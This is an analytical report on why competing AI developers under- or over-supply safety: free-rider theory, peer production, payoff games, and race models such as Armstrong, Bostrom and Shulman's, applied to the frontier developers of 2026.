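# Collective action among AI developers on safety: the theories and the evidence

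## The coordination problem among AI developers

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models in the world. Executives and researchers at several of them have said publicly that the work should go more slowly, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Social scientists treat situations like this as collective action problems, in which several parties share a goal but each could leave the burden to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an everyday example from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

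The worry is that competition leaves all AI developers with less safety than they would choose together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems, tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The panel gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm (more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses) if nobody adds new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues point out that these numbers are averages of opinions, not measured frequencies.

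### The frontier at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify, and which of them leads depends on the measure. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' blind votes, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the new models on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Meta was close behind, with the fourth-placed model on Arena. These four companies,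 along with xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on safety in September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are behind the leaders. How far behind also depends on the measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena's overall list, was 22nd, but Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was ninth for front-end programming. The gap was wider on the Artificial Analysis index, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 in early November, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models,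 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The group of AI developers is closer in size to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand, which should make coordination easier. But the developers are nearly tied, so each week of delay loses a developer significant ground to its competitors.

### What developers could coordinate on

The literature has no settled list of joint actions that AI developers might take. The three categories below are this report's own, based on what a developer gives up and how much of that its rivals can see.

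Shared findings are safety knowledge, tests and tools that one developer supplies and all can use. They come close to a pure public good, which benefits all members of a group, including those who did not help to supply it. A street lamp, for example, lights the road for a neighbour who refused to pay for it, and his use of it leaves no less light for anyone else. Amodei described this kind of good in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) when he wrote that other companies could adopt safety techniques once someone published them. The supplier spends researchers' time and perhaps loses an advantage, while the others can free ride, or benefit without contributing. Rivals see at once what a company publishes, but they do not see the findings it keeps to itself.

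Common precautions are safeguards that each developer applies to its own models and expects its rivals to apply to theirs. The burden recurs with every model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists testing, data curation and research into social effects, as well as losses of performance, such as a cap on the speed of a self-driving car. Safeguards can also block honest customers' requests. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 partly by saying that it blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. Outsiders can observe only some precautions. Anyone with an account can check whether a rival's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but nobody outside the company can check how well it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)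 or what its internal monitoring catches. This explains the interest in auditors. In December the signatories of the White House accord agreed that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

Conventions and safety norms can both keep such precautions in place. A convention is a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to. Driving on the right is a convention, and it needs little policing because drivers who depart from it endanger themselves. A common format for reporting dangerous behaviour in models would also be a convention if developers settled on one. A safety norm is a precaution that developers expect of one another, whether or not anyone has written it down or enforces it. Climbers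 similarly expect each other to check knots before a climb. A climber in a hurry might want to skip the check, but his partner will think less of him if he does. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is a norm in this sense, because a developer saves money by skipping the tests even when all the others run them.

Restraint means delaying or forgoing development or release for the sake of safety. A developer that holds back loses time, which is what developers compete over most directly. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a long time among companies a few months apart. How much such a delay hurts a developer depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and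 know more about what customers want, and that a weak first-mover advantage would make a race to the bottom on safety less likely. Their analysis assumes the advantage is at least moderate. Restraint is also hard to observe. Releases are public, but training happens inside data centres, and a rival that learns of a delay cannot easily tell whether the developer was being cautious or its model was not ready anyway.

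The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two ways of contributing to a public good. People can give resources to a pooled effort, as volunteers for military service do, or they can refrain from something harmful, as firms do when they limit pollution. AI developers contribute in the first way when they share findings, in the second when they exercise restraint, and in both when they adopt common precautions. One generous developer can supply a useful test for the whole industry, but it cannot exercise restraint on behalf of the others.

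### The range of problems under the name

The most general survey is de Neufville and Baum's 2021 review, *Collective action on artificial intelligence*. They define collective action broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result, so it includes joint work to make AI more capable as well as joint work to make it safer. In a summary of the review, de Neufville (2021) says collective action is needed to agree on rules and standards, to develop AI that benefits people broadly and not only its makers, and to avoid competition or conflict that leads to unsafe AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term more narrowly and treats "race dynamics" as separate from collective action problems. De Neufville and Baum count a dangerous race as one such problem. Their broader usage is more convenient here because the same reasoning about costs and expectations applies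 to races and other collective action problems.

De Neufville and Baum mainly distinguish situations in which individual and collective interests converge from those in which they diverge. Interests converge when developers need to agree on a common technical platform, because every developer gains from a shared standard. Failures there come mostly from confusion, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. Interests diverge in an adversarial race, where a developer may understand the situation perfectly and still gain from doing what harms the group. De Neufville and Baum also consider whether a supplier can exclude those who do not pay, whether one party's use of a good leaves less for others, and whether a single actor's effort is enough or many must contribute. They identify three families of remedies in the older literature (government regulation,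 private markets and self-organisation by a community) and expect none of them to solve all these kinds of problem alone.

### Careful or fast: two versions of one game

A small table can show exactly how diverging interests differ from converging ones. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and each represents everything the developer cares about, from profit to its own share of any harm. Higher is better.

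| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A is fast | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being fast is better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both are fast and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

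Suppose that a developer racing ahead alone runs a serious risk of a disaster that would hurt it too, through lawsuits, a collapse of public trust or worse. This lowers its payoff from 5 to 2, and nothing else in the table changes. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The game has become an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria, because neither developer can gain by switching alone. Both developers prefer the careful outcome, but they can still get stuck in the fast one.

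Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. Being careful earns A an average of 3*p*, and being fast earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so being careful is the better choice for A when *p* is above one half. In the original game, being fast earns 1 + 4*p*, which exceeds 3*p* at every value of *p*, so A does better by being fast however much it trusts B.

Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a value in this calculation. High trust means a high *p*. The other four are large gains from mutual cooperation (the 3), a limited loss for a developer that is careful when its rival is not (the 0), a limited gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 5 or 2), and a heavy shared loss when both defect (the 1). If the lone careful developer in the assurance game got 0.5 instead of 0, for instance, the trust it needs in order to cooperate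 would fall from one half to one third.

The remedy depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the incentives, and a penalty of more than 2 points for going fast would be enough, because being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. In the assurance game, no penalty is necessary, but the developers need good reason to trust each other. A rival's promise to be careful is weak evidence, because even a developer that plans to go fast benefits from making it. That developer gets 2 points if the other is careful and only 1 if the other goes fast. Evidence that would look different if the promise were false, such as the results of an outside inspection, is a better basis for trust.

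Observers disagree about whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the term in a headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, for its report on a 2026 petition for a coordinated slowdown signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states towards superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the technology is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did. On this view, the main task is to build enough mutual confidence. The paper adds that no realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, but this point applies poorly to companies because governments can fine them.

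Nor does a shared danger by itself turn the one game into the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry but still predicts free riding, because competitors would bear most of the losses. In the table, if the expected damage is 3 points but the fast developer bears only half of it, its payoff drops from 5 to 3.5, and moving fast is still the better choice. The size of the risk also matters. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better than two safe ones when disaster is unlikely, so there is no dilemma to solve. Mutual safety gives higher payoffs only when the highest risk a player can accumulate exceeds about 13%. Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game they are playing, and a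 remedy that suits one may seem pointless to another.

### Three families of theory

When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures for it, but even if it is true, theories of collective action disagree about this small mechanism.

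Individualist accounts start with what each party gains or loses by contributing, and the payoff table is one of their tools. On this view, the rival adopts the practice because losing good researchers would hurt it more than the practice does, and it would drop the practice if researchers stopped caring. These accounts include the economist Mancur Olson's work on why groups fail to supply what their members want and the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's work on why volunteers sometimes supply it anyway.

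Structural accounts start with how the group is put together, including who is large, who is linked to whom and which rules bind them. In Amodei's account, recruits have influence because a few companies hire from the same pool, so a preference expressed to one soon reaches the rest. The same candidates might change nothing if they were spread over five hundred small firms with no common rules. Amodei also says that the pull is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, which is a claim about its position in the group.

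Practice-based accounts start with the activities people learn and carry out together and the standards they hold one another to. A new recruit arrives at a developer with an idea of what decent safety work looks like, probably learned alongside people who now work at competing developers. A company that falls short of that idea loses standing with its staff and with applicants. On these accounts, a payoff table takes for granted the meanings of "careful" and "fast", which need to be explained first. Two developers can reward each other for care, or punish a lack of it, only if their staff already agree on what a careful test is.

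## Why individuals and firms contribute or free ride

Individualist accounts, which leave aside where a developer gets its idea of careful work, mostly start from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson asked when people who share an interest will each find it worthwhile to help pursue it. He concluded that a group may do nothing even when every member wants the same thing, knows how to get it and behaves sensibly.

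A member who contributes pays the full cost of its contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a good is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction *F* of that value. The member will supply the good at a cost of *C* only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. The group as a whole gains whenever *V* is greater than *C*, which is a much easier condition to meet. As a result, nobody supplies many of the goods that would benefit the group.

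### A shared test for three developers, and for thirty

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $10 million to build and is worth a total of $36 million to the developers who would use it. These numbers are invented. The table shows the position of a developer considering paying the full cost itself.

| $ million | 3 equal developers | 30 equal developers | 30 developers, one of which gets half the value |
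|---|---|---|---|
| Its own benefit | 12 | 1.2 | 18 |
| Cost of the suite | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Its net gain | 2 | −8.8 | 8 |

In the group of three, any developer gains by building the suite, even if the other two pay nothing. In the group of thirty equal developers, whoever builds it loses $8.8 million, so nobody does, even though the group as a whole would gain $26 million.

Splitting the cost does not by itself remove the incentive to free ride. A one-thirtieth share is about $333,000. If that money buys one-thirtieth of the tests, it creates $1.2 million of value for the group, but the contributor gets only $40,000 of it. In the group of three, each dollar spent creates the same $3.60 of value, but $1.20 of it goes back to the spender. With these numbers, contributing pays only in groups of three or fewer.

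Even the group of three may end up without tests. Each developer would gain $2 million by building the suite, but $12 million if another developer built it. Suppose the three decide at the same moment and cannot talk. If all three follow the same strategy, the only stable one leaves each of them indifferent between building and waiting. Building brings $2 million for certain, so waiting must bring $2 million on average, which requires a one-in-six chance that at least one of the other two builds. Each developer then builds with a probability of about 9%, and the chance that nobody builds is about 76%. Developers who can talk, or who can watch each other for a few months, should do better, but even a group whose members are all willing to pay for the suite can wait a long time for one of them to build it.

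The example also assumes that the total value stays at $36 million however many developers share it. That suits a fixed pot of money, but a thirtieth developer can run a test suite without taking anything from the other twenty-nine. If the suite were worth $12 million to each of them, any one of the thirty would gain by building it alone. Growth therefore doesn't remove the incentive to build if each member's benefit stays the same. But thirty developers are harder to organise than three, and one that doesn't contribute is harder to notice. Each is also slightly more tempted to wait, so the chance that nobody builds in the guessing game above rises from 76% with three developers to about 83% with thirty.

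### Large members and private rewards

Olson allowed for exceptions to this logic. One member may be large enough to pay alone, like the developer in the last column of the table. It builds the suite and gains $8 million, and the other twenty-nine gain about $620,000 each without paying. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small. However, the large member pays only for work that benefits it more than it costs. If an extension to the suite cost $10 million and was worth $16 million to the group, the large developer's half would be $8 million, so it would not build the extension.

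A group can also reward members that contribute or penalize those that don't. Olson called these rewards and penalties selective incentives. A developer in the group of thirty that pays its $333,000 is about $293,000 worse off, so a reward worth more than that, available only to developers that pay, will persuade it to pay. On Olson's account, American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits. The association could then lobby for all doctors, including those who had never joined. Trade unions added penalties, such as agreements that kept non-members out of jobs. For AI developers, the reward might be a certificate that large customers insist on, and the penalty might be a fine. But someone has to set up such a scheme, and because it benefits the whole group, each member would prefer to leave that work to the others.

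### Why volunteers contribute anyway

Wikipedia is hard to explain in these terms, because each writer's share of the benefit is minute and nobody fines readers who never write. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, tried to explain this kind of work, which he called peer production. In peer production, many contributors choose their own tasks, and neither prices nor managers direct them. His main example was the free operating system Linux. Another was a NASA project in which tens of thousands of volunteers marked craters on Mars in five-minute stints, a job that people with doctorates would normally do full time. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because managing people sometimes costs less than buying each piece of work on a market. His theory doesn't account for most contributors to free software, who have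 no boss and aren't paid for their work.

Benkler begins by dividing a person's total reward for an action, *R*, into three parts: money (*M*), the pleasure of the activity itself (*H*, for hedonic) and social-psychological rewards (*SP*), such as status, companionship or a sense that the work means something. In simplified form, *R* = *M* + *H* + *SP*. Payment can raise or lower the social reward, depending on what people take it to mean in that setting. Offering to pay the host of a dinner party, for example, would spoil the evening. Benkler also assumes that extra money is worth less to people who already have enough. A wealthy person may happily volunteer to serve lunch at a soup kitchen but would not do the same job for wages, because adding pay can lower that person's total reward.

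Benkler uses this to identify a range of work that markets and firms will miss. For example, if a correction to a program is worth $5 to its users but agreeing on a price and making the payment would cost $20, no firm will buy it. A volunteer will still supply it if thanking her on a mailing list takes almost no effort and she values the thanks and the fun more than her trouble. The smaller the pieces of work, the more of them fall into this range.

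The design of a project therefore matters as much as the generosity of its contributors. Benkler names three conditions. The work must be modular, so that people can produce the parts separately and at different times. Most modules must be small enough that people with weak motives will still do them. And integration, which includes checking the quality of contributions and combining them, must take few resources. Thirty people would each have to spend 500 hours on a 15,000-hour job, which few would do for fun, but thirty thousand people would need only half an hour each. Modules of different sizes are better still, because enthusiasts can take on larger ones.

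Combining contributions can be the hardest part of peer production. The NASA project averaged many volunteers' marks on the same crater, so one careless person did little damage. Wikipedia relied on a shared norm of objectivity, and the technology news site Slashdot had users rate one another's comments. Linux used a hierarchy of reviewers, so peer production can include people with some authority over others' work.

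These conditions explain why Benkler expects large groups to succeed where Olson expects them to fail. Olson reasons that a larger group leaves each member a smaller share of the benefit, while Benkler reasons that it includes more people who enjoy the work. If one person in a thousand is willing to contribute, a community of a thousand has one volunteer and a community of a million has a thousand. The other 999,000 do no harm, because reading an article does not use it up. If one contributor drops out, another can take over the missing piece. A large audience can even encourage contributors who hope for a reputation or for consulting work.

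Benkler thinks free riders can sometimes do harm. He suggests that volunteers who ran discussion boards for the internet company AOL may have left because they realised their work was making the company more valuable. Free-software licences guard against a related danger, that someone will take the common product and shut out its contributors. Yet programmers kept contributing to free software even though some people made fortunes from Linux while leaders of major projects earned only honour. Benkler leaves it to later research to explain when other people's profits discourage volunteers.

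### Whether there was a dilemma to solve

In both theories, a party contributes if *F* × *V* + *r* is greater than *C*, where *r* is the total private reward from contributing. Olson takes *r* to be zero unless somebody arranges a reward, while Benkler thinks much of it comes from the work itself. If *r* alone is greater than *C*, the party contributes regardless of its share of the benefit or how many others free ride.

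Hetcher (2009), in *Hume's Penguin, or, Yochai Benkler and the Nature of Peer Production*, argues that people who contribute because they enjoy it never faced a collective action problem of Olson's kind. Benkler had presented peer production as an answer to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. Hetcher writes that the tragedy is "not solved but dissolved" if contributing is already the best choice in a single round. A herder does better by adding a cow whatever the others do, so he refrains only if something outweighs that gain, such as neighbours who will refuse to deal with him later. A person who edits an encyclopaedia because she likes doing it needs no such incentive.

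Hetcher's best evidence is that contributors don't punish people who give nothing. He estimates that people who use Wikipedia without writing for it outnumber contributors about a thousand to one, and the contributors do not seem to mind. If they felt exploited, they would try to penalise those people. Online communities do act against vandals and bullies, but they are responding to damage, which is consistent with Hetcher's reading.

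Hetcher then classifies peer production as a convention, in which people take part because others do. This is less convincing as a general claim. It fits a multiplayer game or a social network, which would be worthless to a lone user, but not someone who would happily write about medieval bridges whether or not anyone else contributed. Most contributors probably fall between these cases, since few people would want to write the only article an encyclopaedia would ever have.

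The distinction affects what a group should do. Herders need penalties or long-term dealings with one another, while a project whose contributors already enjoy the work needs smaller tasks and easier ways to join, and should be careful about introducing money. Hetcher also notes that some of Benkler's rewards belong in Olson's category. A programmer who contributes to improve her job prospects needs other people to remember what she did, so her motive depends on repeated dealings and disappears where nobody keeps track.

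Two later papers by Benkler bear on Hetcher's objection without addressing it. Benkler (2017), in *Peer Production, the Commons, and the Future of the Firm*, puts intrinsic and social motives at the centre of innovation, which comes close to accepting Hetcher's premise that contributors gain directly. He gives more attention to a different advantage of peer production, which is that volunteers who pick their own tasks can use what they know without explaining it to anyone. To pay for a task or assign it, someone must first describe it, and much of what skilled people know is hard to describe. He adds that projects with high, concentrated capital costs tend to stay inside firms, a limit that matters for AI.

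Contributors' motives are mixed. Hetcher had suggested that limited altruism, directed where it does the most good, might explain why people contribute better than social rewards do. Benkler's *Peer Production and Cooperation*, an undated draft for a handbook, describes research that compared 850 Wikipedia contributors' editing records with their behaviour in laboratory games. People who returned others' cooperation in the games tended to edit more, but this did not explain the work of the most prolific editors. A taste for displaying awards from other editors predicted their work instead. According to Benkler, the experiments rule out pure altruism as a significant motive. They also complicate Hetcher's account, because people who reciprocate cooperation care what others contribute, even if they never punish anyone.

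### When the contributors are companies

When a company contributes to a shared test, it pays for the hours its staff spend on it, and its directors have to justify the expense. Its employees' enjoyment of the work and concern for their professional standing also influence the company. A researcher who wants colleagues elsewhere to read her work may turn down an employer that forbids publication, or ask for more money to accept one. Allowing publication can therefore help a company recruit researchers and limit what it has to pay them.

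The groups also differ in size. If one in a thousand contributes, a million users will produce about a thousand volunteers, but five companies will most likely produce none. This matters less for shared findings, which academics, independent researchers and customers can also contribute, than for a developer's own precautions, which outsiders cannot take on its behalf.

The most important difference between companies and individual volunteers is that companies compete with the people who use their contributions. Reading a Wikipedia article takes nothing from the person who wrote it, but a developer that publishes a way to make models more dependable may help its rivals improve their products. Benkler argues that free riders don't reduce a contributor's enjoyment of the good. That applies to using the information, but not to the commercial lead that came from being the only one to have it.

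Software companies have faced this problem for decades, and many contribute anyway. Benkler cites research published in 2010 in which almost 40% of firms that develop software said they spent development time on free and open-source projects. Their reasons were often commercial. IBM, for example, put money into Linux and sold the servers that ran it, and its engineers' involvement meant it did not have to depend on other firms' proprietary software. Benkler adds that a company that wants outside help must credibly commit not to take over the result, for instance through a licence that keeps the work open to everyone.

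AI companies can have similar motives for publishing safety tests. A public test may reassure customers who are nervous about AI in general. If the company's own models score well, the test also advertises them, so companies are likely to be keener to publish tests on which their models do well. A company also saves money if outsiders find the errors in its tools.

Many tests suit peer production in other respects too. A suite can consist of thousands of separate questions, and a specialist might write a good one in an afternoon. Somebody has to check them, though, and questions about building weapons may be too dangerous to release. Developers might also train their models on the published questions, and a high score would then mean little. Research on the inner workings of a frontier model is less suited to peer production because it requires access to the weights and a great deal of computing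 power. Benkler expects firms to keep such capital-intensive projects in-house.

Restraint meets almost none of Benkler's conditions, because volunteers cannot hold back on a developer's behalf. Benkler also says explicitly that free riders are tolerable only if they merely fail to contribute and do not undermine what the others produce. A developer that speeds up while its rivals pause undermines the pause, which was supposed to leave more time before dangerous systems arrived. In this respect restraint is like a commons. Hetcher likewise contrasts a commons, which a few free riders or even one can destroy, with an encyclopaedia, which survives millions of them.

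### Customers, courts and reputation

Whether a developer takes common precautions depends largely on whether it has private reasons to be careful. Customers provide some of these reasons. A bank will not keep paying for an assistant that leaks account details, so the developer itself benefits from preventing leaks. Collective action theory is not needed to explain that kind of care. But customers reward the safety they can notice, and some precautions annoy them. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks fewer legitimate requests is aimed at customers who had run into the safeguards. Better-targeted safeguards can improve both safety and sales, but where the two conflict, customers may push a developer towards weaker safeguards. Customers also have little reason to pay more for a safeguard that protects only strangers, such as one that stops a terrorist group from stealing model weights.

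Liability law can fill part of this gap by making a developer pay for harm to people who were never its customers. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage. On average it prevents $500 million of harm, well over its cost. But if the developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected damages, so the developer would do better financially to skip the precaution. The expected saving is even smaller if a court might fail to trace the disaster to the right company.

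A company shares part of its reputation with the rest of its industry. As in the insurance argument described earlier, a careless developer bears only part of the damage it does to that shared reputation. Developers also earn little credit for precautions that outsiders cannot check, such as internal monitoring.

These motives can weaken one another, at least inside a company. Benkler reviews evidence that payment can make people less willing to do something for its own sake, although open-source projects have successfully combined paid and unpaid work when the funders did not control the project. Researchers who come to see their safety papers as marketing may put less effort into them, much as the AOL volunteers seem to have lost motivation. An employer can probably make up some of the loss with salary, which AOL did not offer its volunteers.

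### Counting what companies publish

None of these writers measured how much of AI companies' safety work is shared. Olson wrote about unions, farmers and professional associations, and Benkler and Hetcher about software, encyclopaedias and websites. The open-source figures show that rival firms will supply shared tools when they can profit from something related. Safety goods have sometimes appeared in this way too. Benkler mentions case studies in which groups outside government and the market produced safety standards for nanotechnology and a code to keep synthetic DNA away from terrorists. Someone chose to study these successes, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

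Counting safety papers and open testing tools would not settle the matter either, because fifty papers might be nearly all of a company's safety findings or a small part of them. The count would also combine contributions that required little sacrifice with ones that required a lot. A better test would compare similar findings that differ in their value to competitors, and check whether companies publish the more valuable ones later or not at all. Companies could supply the missing information by letting auditors see their unpublished safety research. Until they do, a company's own description of its openness is weak evidence, because the company gains from seeming generous.

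### Predictions

The individualist account predicts that developers and outsiders will share findings when the work takes little effort and comes in small, separate pieces, even if most users contribute nothing in return. The prediction fails if developers routinely keep their tests private when publishing them would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to a rival. It also fails if open testing projects regularly end for lack of contributors even when their tasks are small and the work is easy to check.

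Olson and Benkler disagree about what happens when the field grows. If Olson's reasoning applies to shared tests, each developer should do less as the number of similar-sized developers rises, and the burden should fall on the one with the most to gain. Under Benkler's reasoning, more participants should produce more and better tests, with a small and enthusiastic minority doing most of the work.

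Developers can be expected to take the most care over common precautions that customers, courts and recruits can see and reward. Spending on hidden safeguards should rise when an auditor makes them visible or the law makes neglect expensive. If developers spent as much on hidden safeguards that protect only outsiders as on visible precautions, without either pressure, private incentives would not explain their behaviour.

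The prediction is that developers will not hold back at their own expense without a private reward or penalty. Anthropic's decision to put off training is an apparent exception, but it does not refute the prediction, because the company may have avoided an expensive accident or pleased its staff and customers. However, anyone can think of a private reward after the event. Hetcher makes this complaint about economists who explain charity by positing a taste for giving. The prediction is testable only if an observer could have named the rewards and roughly valued them beforehand. It would then be false if developers repeatedly gave up more, in lost revenue or lost ground to competitors, than those rewards were worth.

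## Racing for a prize under a shared risk

The earlier payoff example showed that a developer may gain by going fast even if a disaster would hurt it too, because others would bear much of the damage. Several researchers have modelled how dangerous this makes technology races. In most of their models, going faster also improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, so each developer goes faster than they would all choose if they set the pace together.

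### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that much of the later work builds on or revises. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

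A team gets 1 if its own AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1. In effect *e* is the size of the prize, because it is the amount a team loses if a rival's AI works instead of its own.

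Suppose first that there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning gives it *s* on average, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more and the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/*µ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which brings an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain exceeds the loss until safety falls to *µ*/(*en*), where the teams stop cutting. If *µ* is at least *en*, they never start. A team has less reason to be careful in a field of five than in a field of two, because only the winner's safety matters and it is less likely to win.

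The table gives the probability of disaster when *µ* is 1.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. At that value, the largest possible gap in skill counts 1.5 times as much as abandoning all precautions.

| | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
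| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams and a larger prize both increase the danger here. In this model, a larger prize never makes the race safer, but more teams sometimes do. This can happen when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *µ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

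Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. The reason is easiest to see in the opposite case, where every team knows every team's skill. Suppose the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead of the second team in skill by Δ. To overtake, the second team must be less careful than the leader by at least Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is how much less it values a rival's safe win than its own. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and no further. If *e* is 1, a leader that is ahead by 1 can take every precaution, while a leader that is ahead by only 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster.

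### When it helps to know a rival's position

Two of these assumptions are extreme: that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), relaxes both in a race between two players. In this version, a lead improves a player's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a separate parameter, decisiveness.

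They found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Players who learn they are close together compete harder and cut corners, while those who learn they are far apart relax, because cutting corners would probably not change the result. In a highly decisive race, the increase in risk from close rivals is the larger effect, as in the original model. In a less decisive race, the decrease from distant rivals is usually larger. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because players who cannot tell where they stand may cut corners just in case.

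Dropping the other assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause harm, makes the race more dangerous. Overall safety then depends partly on the player that is behind, which tends to take more risks, and each player can free ride on the other's precautions. Emery and colleagues compare this to cutting carbon emissions, where everyone's effort counts. This version is closer to the present situation, because millions of people already use models from several competing developers.

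It is less clear how decisive the present race is. Public rankings give developers a fair idea of where their rivals' released models stand, and the leaders are close, which is the dangerous case. But the leader differs from one measure to the next, and no company has taken the whole market by coming first on one of them. A small lead has not been very decisive so far, but it might become more so if AI systems began to do most of the research on their successors, because the lead could then grow by itself.

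### Why a firm might race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, when the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number, but they still race above that number, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

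A firm can have reason to race to build AGI even if it expects winning to do it more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. Whoever wins, there is a 15% chance of a disaster in which every firm would lose 1,000. Winning is then worth 85 − 150, or −65, on average. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win still faces the disaster and gets −150 on average, so if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, the firm would rather do it itself. Dziuda gave essentially this explanation in an article from her own university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

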